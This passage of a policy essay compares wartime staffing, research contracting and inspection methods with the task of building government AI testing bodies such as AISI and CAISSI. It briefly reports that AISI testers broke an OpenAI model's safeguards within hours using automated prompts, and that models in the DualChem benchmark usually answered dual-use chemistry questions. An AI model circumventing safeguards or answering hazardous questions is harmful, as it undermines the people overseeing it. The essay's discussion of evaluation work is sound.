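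Machines drove much of the growth in staff. Alan Turing, a mathematician who joined in 1939, designed the bombe, an electromechanical device that helped find the settings of Enigma machines. The first prototype arrived in May 1940, but the agency still had as few as six bombes in late summer 1941, because they were complex and few people had the expertise to build them. By 1945 it had about 200, plus shared use of more than 100 in the United States. A bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, and most were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. Weekly staff returns, which began in March 1942, show 159 Wrens that month, 613 at the end of the year, 1,874 in December 1943 and 2,546 at the peak in the winter of 1944. Until the end of 1943 their number doubled about every six months. The number of air force women, many of whom ran communications equipment, rose from 162 in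 March 1942 to 1,553 in December 1944.

By the autumn of 1941 the agency had too few people to support its codebreakers. On 21 October Turing and three colleagues, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, bypassed their managers and wrote to Winston Churchill. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces part of the letter. The punch-card section had stopped its night shift because it lacked about twenty untrained women clerks, and this delayed solving the German navy's settings by at least twelve hours every day. Messages from the Middle East had gone unread since May because the agency lacked about twenty trained typists. The four also asked for Wrens to help test the bombes and warned that the army might call up some of their skilled men.

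According to the letter, the shortage lasted for months because the section was so small, and needed so few people, that the officials who allocated labour could not see why it was urgent. Churchill ordered his chief military assistant, General Ismay, to give the codebreakers everything they wanted "on extreme priority". Four weeks later Ismay reported that the supply of staff was improving very rapidly but was not yet complete.

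The agency reorganised in February 1942. Denniston lost control after the letter and a long quarrel between sections over access to the few bombes, and his deputy, Edward Travis, took charge. Codebreakers and translators kept much of the informality of a college common room, but managers came to organise machine and communications work like a production line, with a strict division of labour. Managers had found the communications work so dull that they thought it necessary to "institute factory methods". Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, argues that nobody planned this change and that the agency mechanised only when a series of crises forced it to.

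The codebreakers' complaint follows from simple arithmetic. Let E, S and M be the numbers of experts, support staff and machines, and let e, s and m be how many of each it takes to keep one German radio network under attack. The number of networks the agency can cover is then the smallest of E/e, S/s and M/m. Take an invented section with 30 codebreakers, 40 operators and 6 machines, where each network needs three codebreakers, ten operators and one machine. The section has enough codebreakers for ten networks and enough machines for six, but only enough operators for four. Hiring ten more codebreakers would not raise coverage. Hiring thirty more operators would raise it to six, and after that only new machines would help. Because relieving one shortage leaves another resource as the limit, a growing agency needs managers who keep track of which resource is short. At Bletchley in 1941, the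 codebreakers had to do this themselves.

The time needed to relieve a wartime shortage depended heavily on what was short.

| What was short | Trigger | Relief | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks and typists at Bletchley | Letter to Churchill, 21 October 1941 | Ismay's report, 18 November 1941 | 4 weeks |
| Federal staff in general | Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | War-service rules, 16 March 1942 | 14 weeks |
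| A list of American specialists | Planning, August 1940 | Roster in use, December 1940 | 4 months |
| A working match of British scientists to posts | Munich crisis, September 1938 | Technical officers, September 1940 | 2 years |
| New radio engineers | Radar shortage, summer 1940 | Last of the first bursars graduate, early 1944 | 3½ years |

The four-week result at the top of the table required a personal order from the prime minister, after the codebreakers had spent months asking through the usual channels.

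### Dollar-a-year men

The American government also borrowed experts from the industries it was organising. The law generally stopped agencies from accepting free labour, so they paid a borrowed executive a token dollar a year while his company kept paying his salary. The government had used this arrangement in the First World War and revived it in 1940. By January 1942 the Office of Production Management, the WPB's predecessor, employed about 250 dollar-a-year men, along with several hundred people who received no pay.

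The method was quick because it avoided nearly everything that slowed normal hiring. Recruits did not have to sit an examination or take a pay cut. Their companies kept their jobs open, and they already knew which factories could make what. Government salaries could not compete with these terms. In 1940 an assistant secretary of the Treasury earned $10,000 a year, a fraction of what a senior manager at a large manufacturer might make.

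In its first annual report, in January 1942, the Truman Committee attacked the government's use of officials who stayed on company payrolls. The Senate had set up the committee under Harry Truman in March 1941 to investigate waste in the defence programme. The committee argued that these men, even when honest, were likely to see problems as their companies did. It also argued that they could pass on useful knowledge of future orders, and that they tended to give contracts to the large firms they knew, at the expense of small ones. It wanted to replace them with officials on the government payroll who had cut their ties to business.

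Donald Nelson, the WPB's chairman, had himself left an executive job at Sears, Roebuck for a government salary. But he told the committee later that month that he could not run war production without these men, many of whom had mortgages and other commitments that a government salary would not cover. Truman gave way but made clear that the committee still disliked the practice. Nelson adopted rules that allowed such an appointment only if no equally qualified person would accept a normal salary. Each recruit had to pass a background investigation, and none could decide matters that directly affected his own firm.

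These rules answered the simplest objection, that a man might award a contract to his employer, but did less about interests shared across an industry. A car executive who never dealt with his own company could still slow the whole industry's conversion from cars to tanks. In March 1942 Robert Guthrie, a WPB official, resigned and accused colleagues from business of holding up conversion in this way. The Truman Committee investigated and criticised the officials he had accused. The WPB went on employing people from business until the end of the war, probably because by then it and its suppliers wanted much the same thing.

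### Pay, hiring rules and clearances for AI bodies

AI bodies face a wider pay gap than Nelson did. The American general pay scale topped out at $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. AISI pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000, or about $195,000. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them call a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Appeals to public service evidently work on some specialists, but nobody knows how many would respond if a government needed a thousand instead of a hundred.

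The AI Security Institute (AISI) reached its pay ceiling by paying outside the ordinary British scale. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, shows that its highest-paid staff receive a civil service base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The allowance nearly doubles their pay without changing their grade, but the employer's pension contribution of almost 29 percent applies only to the base salary. The post is also outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists.

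The United States has several similar arrangements. IFP recommends paying senior researchers above the general scale through special categories for scientific and professional posts or through the "excepted service", which is exempt from the usual competitive hiring procedures. Agencies can also borrow staff from one another, universities and some non-profit organisations. The pending House bill would add up to 15 specialists hired outside the normal rules.

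CAISSI lacks money for posts, which is a simpler problem than its pay scale. On 30 September 2026 its careers page listed six teams, each marked "not hiring at this time". IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and CAISSI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, enough for roughly 43 such people and nothing else. Higher salaries on the same budget would mean fewer staff, so better hiring rules will help only after Congress or the department provides money for posts.

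Recruitment and security clearance can each take months. The US government has taken about 100 days on average to fill a job in recent years, against its own target of 80. AISI's advertisement describes a written application, a screening interview, a take-home test and three further interviews. In early 2025 the fastest nine-tenths of American top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. If an agency hires first and clears afterwards, and the recruit cannot start without the clearance, the total is about eleven months. The pending bill would expect CAISSI to define the systems it tests within 180 days of becoming law, so a specialist hired this way would arrive after the definition was due. An agency can shorten the wait by starting people on unclassified work or by recruiting people who already hold clearances, though recruiting cleared people favours those who have worked for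 government before.

Citizenship and residence rules also narrow the field of candidates. CAISSI accepts only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. AISI may hire people of any nationality, but one of its posts required a security clearance that normally calls for five years' residence in Britain. The American rule excludes many leading AI researchers. A count by the think tank MacroPolo for 2022 found that about as many leading researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China as in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become US citizens, but many have not.

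Similar security restrictions in wartime Britain kept Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist from Austria, off secret radar work at Birmingham, so he studied uranium instead. In March 1940 he and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, wrote the memorandum that showed an atomic bomb was feasible. The case suggests that an agency can use people who cannot get security clearance by giving them important work that is not yet secret. An AI body could, for example, have them design tests for public models.

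IFP reports that organisations comparable to an AI testing body have about six to ten technical staff for each support worker, whereas at Bletchley the operators and clerks far outnumbered the codebreakers. Software now does much of the repetitive work. AISI's testers use an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model, and they recently broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. But IFP also describes evaluators who comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or merely guessed, a backlog like those the typists would have cleared. AI models can do some of this reading, but they may miss the same things as the models under test. A testing body is therefore more likely to be short of computing power, access to models and experienced managers than of clerks. AISI's advertisement for a manager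 to untangle dependencies between projects suggests that it has run into the shortage of managers.

### Experts who already work for the overseen firms

Most of the scientists on the British and American registers had no financial stake in the decisions the government wanted them to make. The people who best understand the newest AI models mostly work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. That makes them more like Nelson's executives than Denniston's dons, except that an AI company may lose a product because of what its former employee finds.

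Share ownership is the easiest tie to a company to end, but selling can be very expensive. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors expected it to reach $900 billion soon. At that valuation, a stake worth $1 million at the start of 2023 would be worth $225 million, before allowing for new shares issued in between. American officials who must sell can defer the tax on their gains, but nobody compensates them for the gains they miss. A strict rule on shares is still right for anybody who makes decisions about a company, although it will exclude some of the best-informed people, and more of them the faster the companies grow.

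The United States could also revive something close to the dollar-a-year arrangement. Federal law generally forbids a company to pay a government employee for government work, but it exempts people who serve without pay and "special government employees", who can work for up to 130 days a year. Conflict-of-interest law still bars them from matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. This restriction resembles Nelson's rule but is stronger because it carries criminal penalties.

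Recusal works less well in AI than it did in war production. The WPB dealt with thousands of manufacturers, so an official who stepped aside from his own firm's business still had plenty to do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. An inspector who used to work for one of them would have to avoid a large share of the job, and might have reason to be hard on its rivals. The rivals would also hesitate to show their secrets to somebody who might soon return to a competitor. A ban on going back for a year or two would reassure them, but it would also deter recruits who want to work in government only briefly.

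So far there is little evidence that specialists hired from AI companies are lenient towards those companies. AISI employs former staff of OpenAI and Google, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's. But this is a weak test, because a company benefits when a friendly laboratory finds a flaw before criminals do, and AISI cannot order anyone to fix it. A conflict of interest would matter most if a government relied on former employees of these companies to block the release of a profitable model, and no government has yet done so.

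A testing body also needs fewer AI company insiders than the debate over pay implies. AISI hires from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies, and much of its work depends on knowledge of hacking, biology or experimental method that people can learn outside AI companies. Insiders are hardest to replace when the body decides what information to request. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, and someone who has trained one knows which records exist and which omissions are suspicious. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so regularly rotating in a few insiders is more useful than keeping a large permanent group.

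It would be sensible to let former company staff design and run tests, but to leave the decision to stop a product to officials who hold no shares and have no plans to join the industry. Nelson's rules kept executives out of decisions about their own companies but left them free to shape policy for their whole industry. Separating testing from decision-making would avoid that weakness, though the officials would still need enough technical judgement to recognise when a tester's report was too lenient.

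## Contracting for expertise outside government

A government can avoid much of the delay in hiring by paying specialists to work where they already are. At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the NDRC decided to contract out research instead of running its own laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this radical for its time, because the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Earlier schemes had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability. Much of what historians know about the NDRC's solution comes from its secretary, Irvin Stewart, who published an administrative history in 1948.

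The NDRC first had to find out who could do the work. In the summer of 1940 it asked universities about their facilities, research staff and current projects. NDRC staff called the resulting list "the Bible" and kept it up to date throughout the war. After Pearl Harbor they surveyed industry in a similar way, looking mainly for firms that could take a device from laboratory trials to production. Because the Bible listed institutions, and a university that took a contract chose its own chemists, the NDRC did not have to match individuals to posts, a task that had slowed Britain's Central Register.

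### From an idea to a contract

Ideas for projects came from the agency's own scientists, the armed services or Allied governments. A section, a small group of specialists responsible for one kind of problem, turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, though he could authorise urgent work immediately. The sections put speed and quality ahead of cost, and preferred contractors that needed the fewest new people, buildings and instruments.

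The medical committee that OSRD added in 1941 instead took proposals from laboratories. More than thirty committees of outside medical researchers gave each proposal a letter grade, and the medical committee usually funded the proposals they recommended.

After Bush approved a project, he could send a letter of intent, which let the contractor start before the contract was signed. Stewart wrote that contractors almost always began this way, weeks or months ahead of the paperwork. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), first wrote to the NDRC about an instrument for measuring oxygen in navy breathing apparatus on 18 June 1941, and Bush authorised the work 37 days later. On 17 February 1942 Pauling (1942) told Stewart that his team had finished three-quarters of the planned work and still had no contract. Waiting for a signature would have delayed the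 $4,250 project by nearly seven months. Because the contract was late, Pauling had to ask Stewart to keep the old project number so that his team could use supplies it had bought with a priority certificate.

The contract required the contractor to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date, but left the choice of methods to the contractor. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, quotes a 1945 letter in which Bush explained why the terms were so general. Neither side knew what the research would find, how it would find it, or how much it would cost, so the agency could not write specifications or invite competing bids. It paid for time and skill, whether or not the project succeeded.

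The agency protected itself by keeping contracts short, often six months, with an informal understanding that it would extend them if progress justified it. This only works if somebody in the agency can tell slow progress from a dead end. But a small agency could get help with legal drafting from another department. In August 1940 Stewart turned to Oscar Cox of the Treasury, whose legal department was the largest in Washington, and Owens considers Cox's expertise essential to OSRD's success.

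### Overheads and patents

Universities also had to heat, maintain and administer their research buildings, and there was no federal policy on who should pay. OSRD adopted a principle of "no profit, no loss". According to IFP's *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, OSRD paid universities an extra 50 percent of the salaries on each contract for overheads, and paid firms an extra 100 percent because they were expected to pay taxes. The university rate was the same whatever a university's actual overheads were.

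Patents caused a more serious dispute. The first contracts let the NDRC alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the view that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign. Stewart explained that the committee was asking companies to take their best people off their own projects and put them, at cost, on government problems that were often close to their regular work. A firm might make a small change to one of its earlier inventions and then lose the right to use the result, or see the government license it to a competitor.

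After long negotiations the NDRC offered a new clause, the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and the government a permanent, royalty-free licence for military and defence purposes. The NDRC had wanted a licence for all government uses but could not get one. Contractors had to report every invention, and if a contractor chose not to patent one, the government could patent it and let the contractor use it free.

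The original "short form" remained in use where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as it did at the big university laboratories. It also covered medical research, where scientists generally disapproved of patents. Contracts on atomic fission began with the long form and switched to the short form once a bomb looked possible. Under this compromise, the NDRC gave up ownership only where it needed a firm's existing knowledge.

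### How far the contracts reached

The NDRC started more than 200 contracts in its first year. Gross and Sampat put spending at $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in the next and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By 1946 OSRD had spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts. At its peak it had 1,500 personnel, only 850 of them full-time paid employees.

By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD research involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, by Stewart's count from a standard directory of scientists. Britain's register had placed about 5 percent of the people on it after thirteen months of war. The comparison overstates OSRD's advantage, because the register also covered thousands of ordinary engineers, many of whom were already doing war work. Even so, OSRD's contracts had enlisted most of the leading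 physicists, and most of them never had to join the government payroll.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The largest project began in the autumn of 1940, when a British mission led by the scientist Sir Henry Tizard gave the United States the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful microwaves. Scientists already understood the principles of radar, but earlier equipment had been too primitive at microwave frequencies for military use. The NDRC decided to open a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had several microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to the sea and an airport for tests. It named the laboratory the Radiation Laboratory to disguise the work.

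Research at the MIT laboratory began on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester. By January they were testing radar sets on the roof, and in February the army asked them to build experimental sets for its aircraft. The US National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* dates MIT's contract to 5 February 1941, 87 days after research began.

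The laboratory produced its first usable output about three months after opening. Working control, the other milestone used for the other bodies, does not apply because the laboratory supervised nobody. It eventually grew to nearly 4,000 people, more than twice as many as OSRD, and supported work on over 100 radar systems. When work on jamming enemy radar became important, the NDRC moved it to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 staff.

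The scientists had planned to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies had the experience to make radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. So the laboratory taught the manufacturers' engineers and followed each design into the factory. By 1943 much of its work had moved from research to engineering, production and deployment.

The early dates are a good guide to how quickly scientists can start work on a well-funded problem, but a poor guide to how long it takes to devise a trustworthy test of AI. The Radiation Laboratory started with a working magnetron, and its staff could test a radar set on the roof and see whether it detected anything. Nobody has an equally clear way to check whether an evaluation has revealed a model's most dangerous abilities.

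### Criticisms of OSRD

OSRD gave most of its money to a few institutions. Ten states received 90 percent of its spending, and most of the radar and rocket budgets went to MIT and Caltech. The committee expected criticism and accepted it, because it saved time to place work where the people and equipment already were. That is a reasonable defence for a war lasting a few years, but the pattern outlasted the war. In related research, Gross and Sampat found long-term effects on where in the country invention took place.

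The committee members were also close to the main contractors. Karl Compton was president of MIT, James Conant of Harvard, and Frank Jewett of Bell Labs, which collaborated on radar. Richard Tolman was a physicist at Caltech. A modern ethics office would object to all four appointments. The "no profit, no loss" rule weakened the objection by removing any direct gain, although a large federal laboratory still brought a university prestige, equipment and staff.

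The flat overhead rates overpaid some institutions and underpaid others, as officials and university administrators recognised at the time. Auditing each institution before paying it would have delayed the research to save a modest sum. The government corrected the method in 1947, when the Office of Naval Research began calculating an average rate for each university from its financial reports. In a short emergency, it seems right to start with a crude rate and improve it later.

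Owens makes a more fundamental criticism of Bush's approach, which was to manage research centrally from Washington and leave the work to private contractors. Owens argues that this let Bush mobilise quickly but also encouraged an uncontrolled spread of arrangements between government and private bodies, and that civilian oversight of military research failed as a result. Bush himself was disappointed by the outcome. The argument does not show that OSRD was slow or wasteful during the war, but it matters for AI because an oversight body has to keep control of its contractors for decades, whereas OSRD closed in 1947.

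Britain organised the work differently. Baxter (1968) notes in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of OSRD, that British research was split among many groups and depended heavily on money that came through the armed services, and that the British made this system work. It produced the magnetron. OSRD's record shows that contracting can be fast, but not that a government has to centralise it.

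### What contracts cannot supply

By 1962 the American government was spending more than $10 billion a year on research and development, up from about $100 million in the late 1930s, and over 80 percent of the work was done outside federal institutions. President Kennedy asked a group of senior officials, led by his budget director, David Bell, whether this had gone too far. They reported that the government should keep relying heavily on contracts, but that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress must control the programmes. Those officials had to include scientists and engineers who were "fully qualified to weigh the views and advice of technical specialists". The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel that advised the Pentagon, reprinted the letter in its report on government laboratories.

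Bell's group worried that a series of individually sensible contracts could gradually leave the government unable to manage its own research. Contractors also paid better and so attracted the people the government needed to supervise them. The Defense Science Board agreed, but feared that "effective technical supervision" could become so rigid that officials would tell researchers exactly what to do. OSRD had avoided both problems. Its division heads were scientists and left contractors to choose their methods. But OSRD could draw on volunteers, whom a permanent agency would have to pay.

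Bell also told Congress, according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), that a government has to do some of the work itself to learn which skills to keep and which to buy. Its work therefore has to overlap with its contractors' work, even though this looks like duplication. An AI testing body that bought every evaluation would have little basis for judging whether the next one was worth buying.

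### Outside evaluators of AI

Outside evaluators are firms, non-profit groups and university teams that test AI models they did not build. Demand for them is growing. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Most evaluators now work for the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that they pick, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

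CAISSI has used an outside company, Scale AI, to build a test. Scale, which develops evaluations for governments and businesses, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on 28 October 2026. It was the first product of a joint research agreement the two announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its skill in building tests.

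DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. They are "dual-use", meaning that people might ask them for either legitimate or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent. The models and the experts often differed in how dangerous they rated a question. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered it. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

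That is a useful finding about safeguards, but the accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Scale wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, and a model's answers to 600 questions measure this only indirectly. Comparing novices who had the model with novices who did not would measure it directly.

Scale kept the questions private because models can learn a widely distributed test and then score well without being safer or more capable. Control of the questions therefore matters to an AI testing body much as patent rights mattered to the NDRC. If a contractor could sell the same questions to developers, the government would have paid for a test that soon stopped measuring safety or capability.

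Twenty months passed between the announcement of the partnership and the first published benchmark. The Radiation Laboratory had a radar set to test within two months. The comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, since Scale and CAISSI may have done other work they have not disclosed, and an announcement is not the start of research. Still, 600 questions in one field is little output for twenty months, if that is typical. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the company could repeat the process in any field the government cares about. He also says the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and Bell's group concluded the same in 1962. Repeating the process in ten fields would give CAISSI ten times as many results to analyse.

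### Research centres as assessors

The United States already has a type of contractor that avoids some of these problems, the federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). A university, company or non-profit runs each FFRDC under a long-term agreement with a government agency. The agreement restricts outside work, so the centre cannot sell its services to the firms it assesses. One example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages.

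Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes that the Defense Department appoint existing centres as independent assessors of frontier AI, with government agencies keeping the final decision. She is responding to an executive order of June 2026 under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for a dangerous level of hacking ability and decides which models meet it. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have federal contracts, secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned, so they could start without the government building anything first.

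The centres would be independent of the developers, but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and it sponsors another of Liu's candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting a customer. This weakens the case for the centres as an outside check, though less than taking money from the company under test would, because the NSA does not profit when a model passes. At least one assessor should have a sponsor outside the Defense Department. The order asks developers for at most 30 days of early access, so the extra step would also have to fit within that time.

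A second proposal would create a new centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that the Commerce Department cannot hire enough specialists under federal pay rules. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the salary limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the limit or more. A centre could pay more than the civil service and let its staff publish their research. A pilot with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year.

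The drawback is the setup time, which for recent centres has been about 18 months from the first announcement. The Commerce Department gave the first public notice of its own cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and contracted with an operator 17 months later, in September 2014. OSRD would have started the work under a letter of intent and settled the contract later. Federal procurement rules still allow similar letter contracts, but officials generally use them for defined, urgent tasks, not to found institutions. Commerce could place urgent evaluations with an existing centre while it set up the new one.

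The department must also show that it has enough expertise to evaluate a new centre before it can sponsor one. A national laboratory therefore cannot replace a competent CAISSI, and under the proposal CAISSI would expand to oversee the laboratory. The rule seems sensible, given what auditors found after the Bell report. *Need For Improved Guidelines In Contracting For Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*, a General Accounting Office report published seven years later, examined the fees that agencies paid these contractors on top of their costs. Bell's group had wanted the fees to fund some independent research and to support the organisations through lean periods. The auditors found that few used them much for independent research and that some were saving them to expand into new fields. The fees totalled only about $9 million a year, but an agency that cannot judge a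 centre's work may not notice when the centre begins to serve its own growth.

### Evaluators who also work for developers

Most AI evaluators are not research centres and can sell their services to anyone. Scale has both business and government customers, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive. This does not show that DualChem is biased, but anyone using it to compare Meta's models with a rival's would want CAISSI itself to run the comparison.

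Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still depend on them in other ways. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, has not charged developers for its evaluations but has received free model access and computing credits from them. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A company might, for example, use a favourable report as a defence after an accident.

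Bell's group described a rule, already widely accepted in 1962, that a firm advising the government on a major piece of equipment should not then seek the contract to develop or supply it. The equivalent for AI would stop a firm from assessing a model for the government if it had helped the developer train or test that model. A complete ban on work for developers would be safer but, like a strict rule on shares, would exclude some of the best-informed people. The narrower rule would leave them free to assess other companies' models, though a firm might still be lenient with a company it hoped to work for later.

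How tempted an evaluator still is to be lenient depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a firm earns $7 million a year from each of three developers and $2 million from a government agency. A harsh report on one developer will cost it that developer's $7 million. A lenient report will cost it the agency's $2 million if the agency finds out, so leniency pays even if discovery is certain. If the agency can also cancel the firm's licence to test for anyone, discovery would cost the firm all $23 million, and leniency stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds 7/23, or about 30 percent.

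The agency's own staff would have to repeat about three in ten evaluations to reach 30 percent if they recognised every lenient report they checked, and about six in ten if they recognised only half.

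## Developing tests and training inspectors

An agency that wants to repeat three in ten of its contractors' evaluations needs tests its own staff can run, and staff who know how to run them. Hiring and contracting bring in people but not methods of checking. Wartime governments had to create or expand such methods for British aircraft in the First World War, and for American munitions and the atomic bomb project in the Second.

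### Aircraft inspection in Britain, 1912–1918

The British government first recognised the need for aircraft inspectors in 1912, when a committee reported on a series of accidents to monoplanes. According to the Grace's Guide entry *Aeronautical Inspection Department*, the War Office formed the department (AID, later the Aeronautical Inspection Directorate) in December 1913. It had 28 staff and worked from a private house at Farnborough, where manufacturers delivered finished machines for a final flight test.

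By August 1914 AID had 49 staff, 12 of them clerks and maintenance workers. By the end of the war it had 10,657. These figures come from the aviation writer Bruce Robertson, quoted in a Great War Forum discussion started by ceebee (2009). Staff doubled about every six and a half months for more than four years, faster than at Bletchley Park.

AID could grow that fast because it split the job by how much judgement each part needed. In April 1917 an MP asked what qualified a woman to check the measurements of aeroplane parts at the Martinsyde factory. The minister answered that women had examined parts for AID since July 1915, worked under close supervision and had "no discretion" in carrying out their instructions (Hansard, 1917). AID called these workers viewers, and at the end of the war its women included 4,274 viewers, 535 examiners and 8 inspectors. A viewer needed to learn how to take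 a set of measurements, which requires much less training than learning how aircraft fail.

The judgement came from people who already had a trade. One was Charles Parsons, a 52-year-old locomotive engine fitter serving in the Australian infantry in France. By August 1916, AID had found him and asked the Australian headquarters to discharge him, but he was killed on 23 August, before the paperwork was finished.

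State inspectors from AID examined materials where they were produced, then the manufacturing process, the parts and the assembled aircraft. Contractors had to replace defective material at their own expense, and could lose current or future contracts if there was too much of it, ministers told Parliament (Hansard, 1918). By 1935 the Air Ministry left as much inspection as it could to the staff of approved firms and used its own inspectors mainly to supervise them (Hansard, 1935). One MP wanted it to delegate even more, because every skilled man who became an inspector was one fewer building aircraft.

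Checking everything took a lot of labour. Historic England's *First World War* puts British output at 50 aircraft a month in the first year of the war and 2,700 a month by 1918. AID had about one employee for each aircraft built per month at the start and about four at the end. The ratio rose partly because AID also took over the navy's inspection and checked everything from engines to tents. Even so, dividing up the work made inspectors quicker to find but did not reduce the number needed. After the Armistice the government cut the staff by 90 percent, and by October 1919 it was down to 300.

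### Acceptance sampling

American statisticians found a way to check more goods with fewer people. Before the war, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories had worked out how to judge a batch of goods, called a lot, from a random sample. *Test Product for Acceptability*, a section of an engineering handbook, explains that the army wanted this method because testing a bullet destroys it. The army would have no bullets left to fire if it tested them all, but if it tested none, it might discover the duds in battle.

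A sampling plan has three numbers: the lot size, the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defects the sample may contain. Take an invented contract for cartridge cases, which an inspector checks with a gauge. Each lot has 5,000 cases. The inspector gauges 100 of them at random and accepts the lot if two or fewer are defective. If a share p of the lot is defective, the chance of finding exactly k defects in the sample is close to

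C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 100. The chance of accepting the lot is the sum of this for k = 0, 1 and 2. For a lot that is 5 percent defective, the three terms are 0.6, 3.1 and 8.1 percent, so the lot passes about 12 percent of the time.

| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance that the plan accepts the lot |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
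| 2% | 68% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

An inspector who can gauge 100 cases an hour needs 50 hours to check the whole lot and one hour to check the sample. Sampling causes two kinds of error. The army will accept about one in eight lots that are 5 percent defective, which Dodge called the consumer's risk. It will also reject about one in twelve lots that are only 1 percent defective, the producer's risk.

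The plan also gives the maker good reason to fix his machines if he has to sort every rejected lot and replace the bad cases. If his lots are 5 percent defective, almost nine in ten will be rejected, and he will spend 50 hours sorting each one. The lots the army receives will average at most about 1.3 percent defective, whatever the quality of his work. Sampling thus moved much of the labour of inspection from the government to the firms with the worst output.

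In December 1940 the War Department asked the American Standards Association for standards on statistical quality control. The foreword, reproduced in the Deming Institute's *Application of Statistical Methods in 1940*, lists a committee that included Dodge, an army ordnance officer, a Census Bureau statistician and a man from a carpet company. Dodge did much of the writing, according to ASQ, the American Society for Quality. In 1942 consultants from industry helped the army's Ordnance Department introduce standard sampling tables, which let inspectors look up the sample size and the acceptance number without knowing the mathematics. The department trained its own inspectors, and the War Production Board sponsored more than 30 eight-day courses for people from industry. The courses could be this short because a few experts had already done the difficult work and put the results into tables.

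### Sequential analysis

Tests with fixed sample sizes still wasted effort. In early 1943 Garret Schuyler, a navy captain, complained to the economist W. Allen Wallis about tests that called for thousands of rounds. Schuyler said a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred that a new method was plainly better or worse. Wallis directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which worked for the OSRD. He and the economist Milton Friedman tried and failed to turn the remark into a proper statistical test, then took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

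Wald solved this by updating the evidence after every item. For the cartridge cases, the inspector divides the probability of the results so far if the lot were 5 percent defective by their probability if it were 1 percent defective. Each defective case multiplies this ratio by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each good case multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The allowed errors set the stopping points. For a producer's risk of 8 percent and a consumer's risk of 12 percent, the inspector rejects the lot when the ratio reaches 0.88/0.08, or 11, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.12/0.92, or about 0.13.

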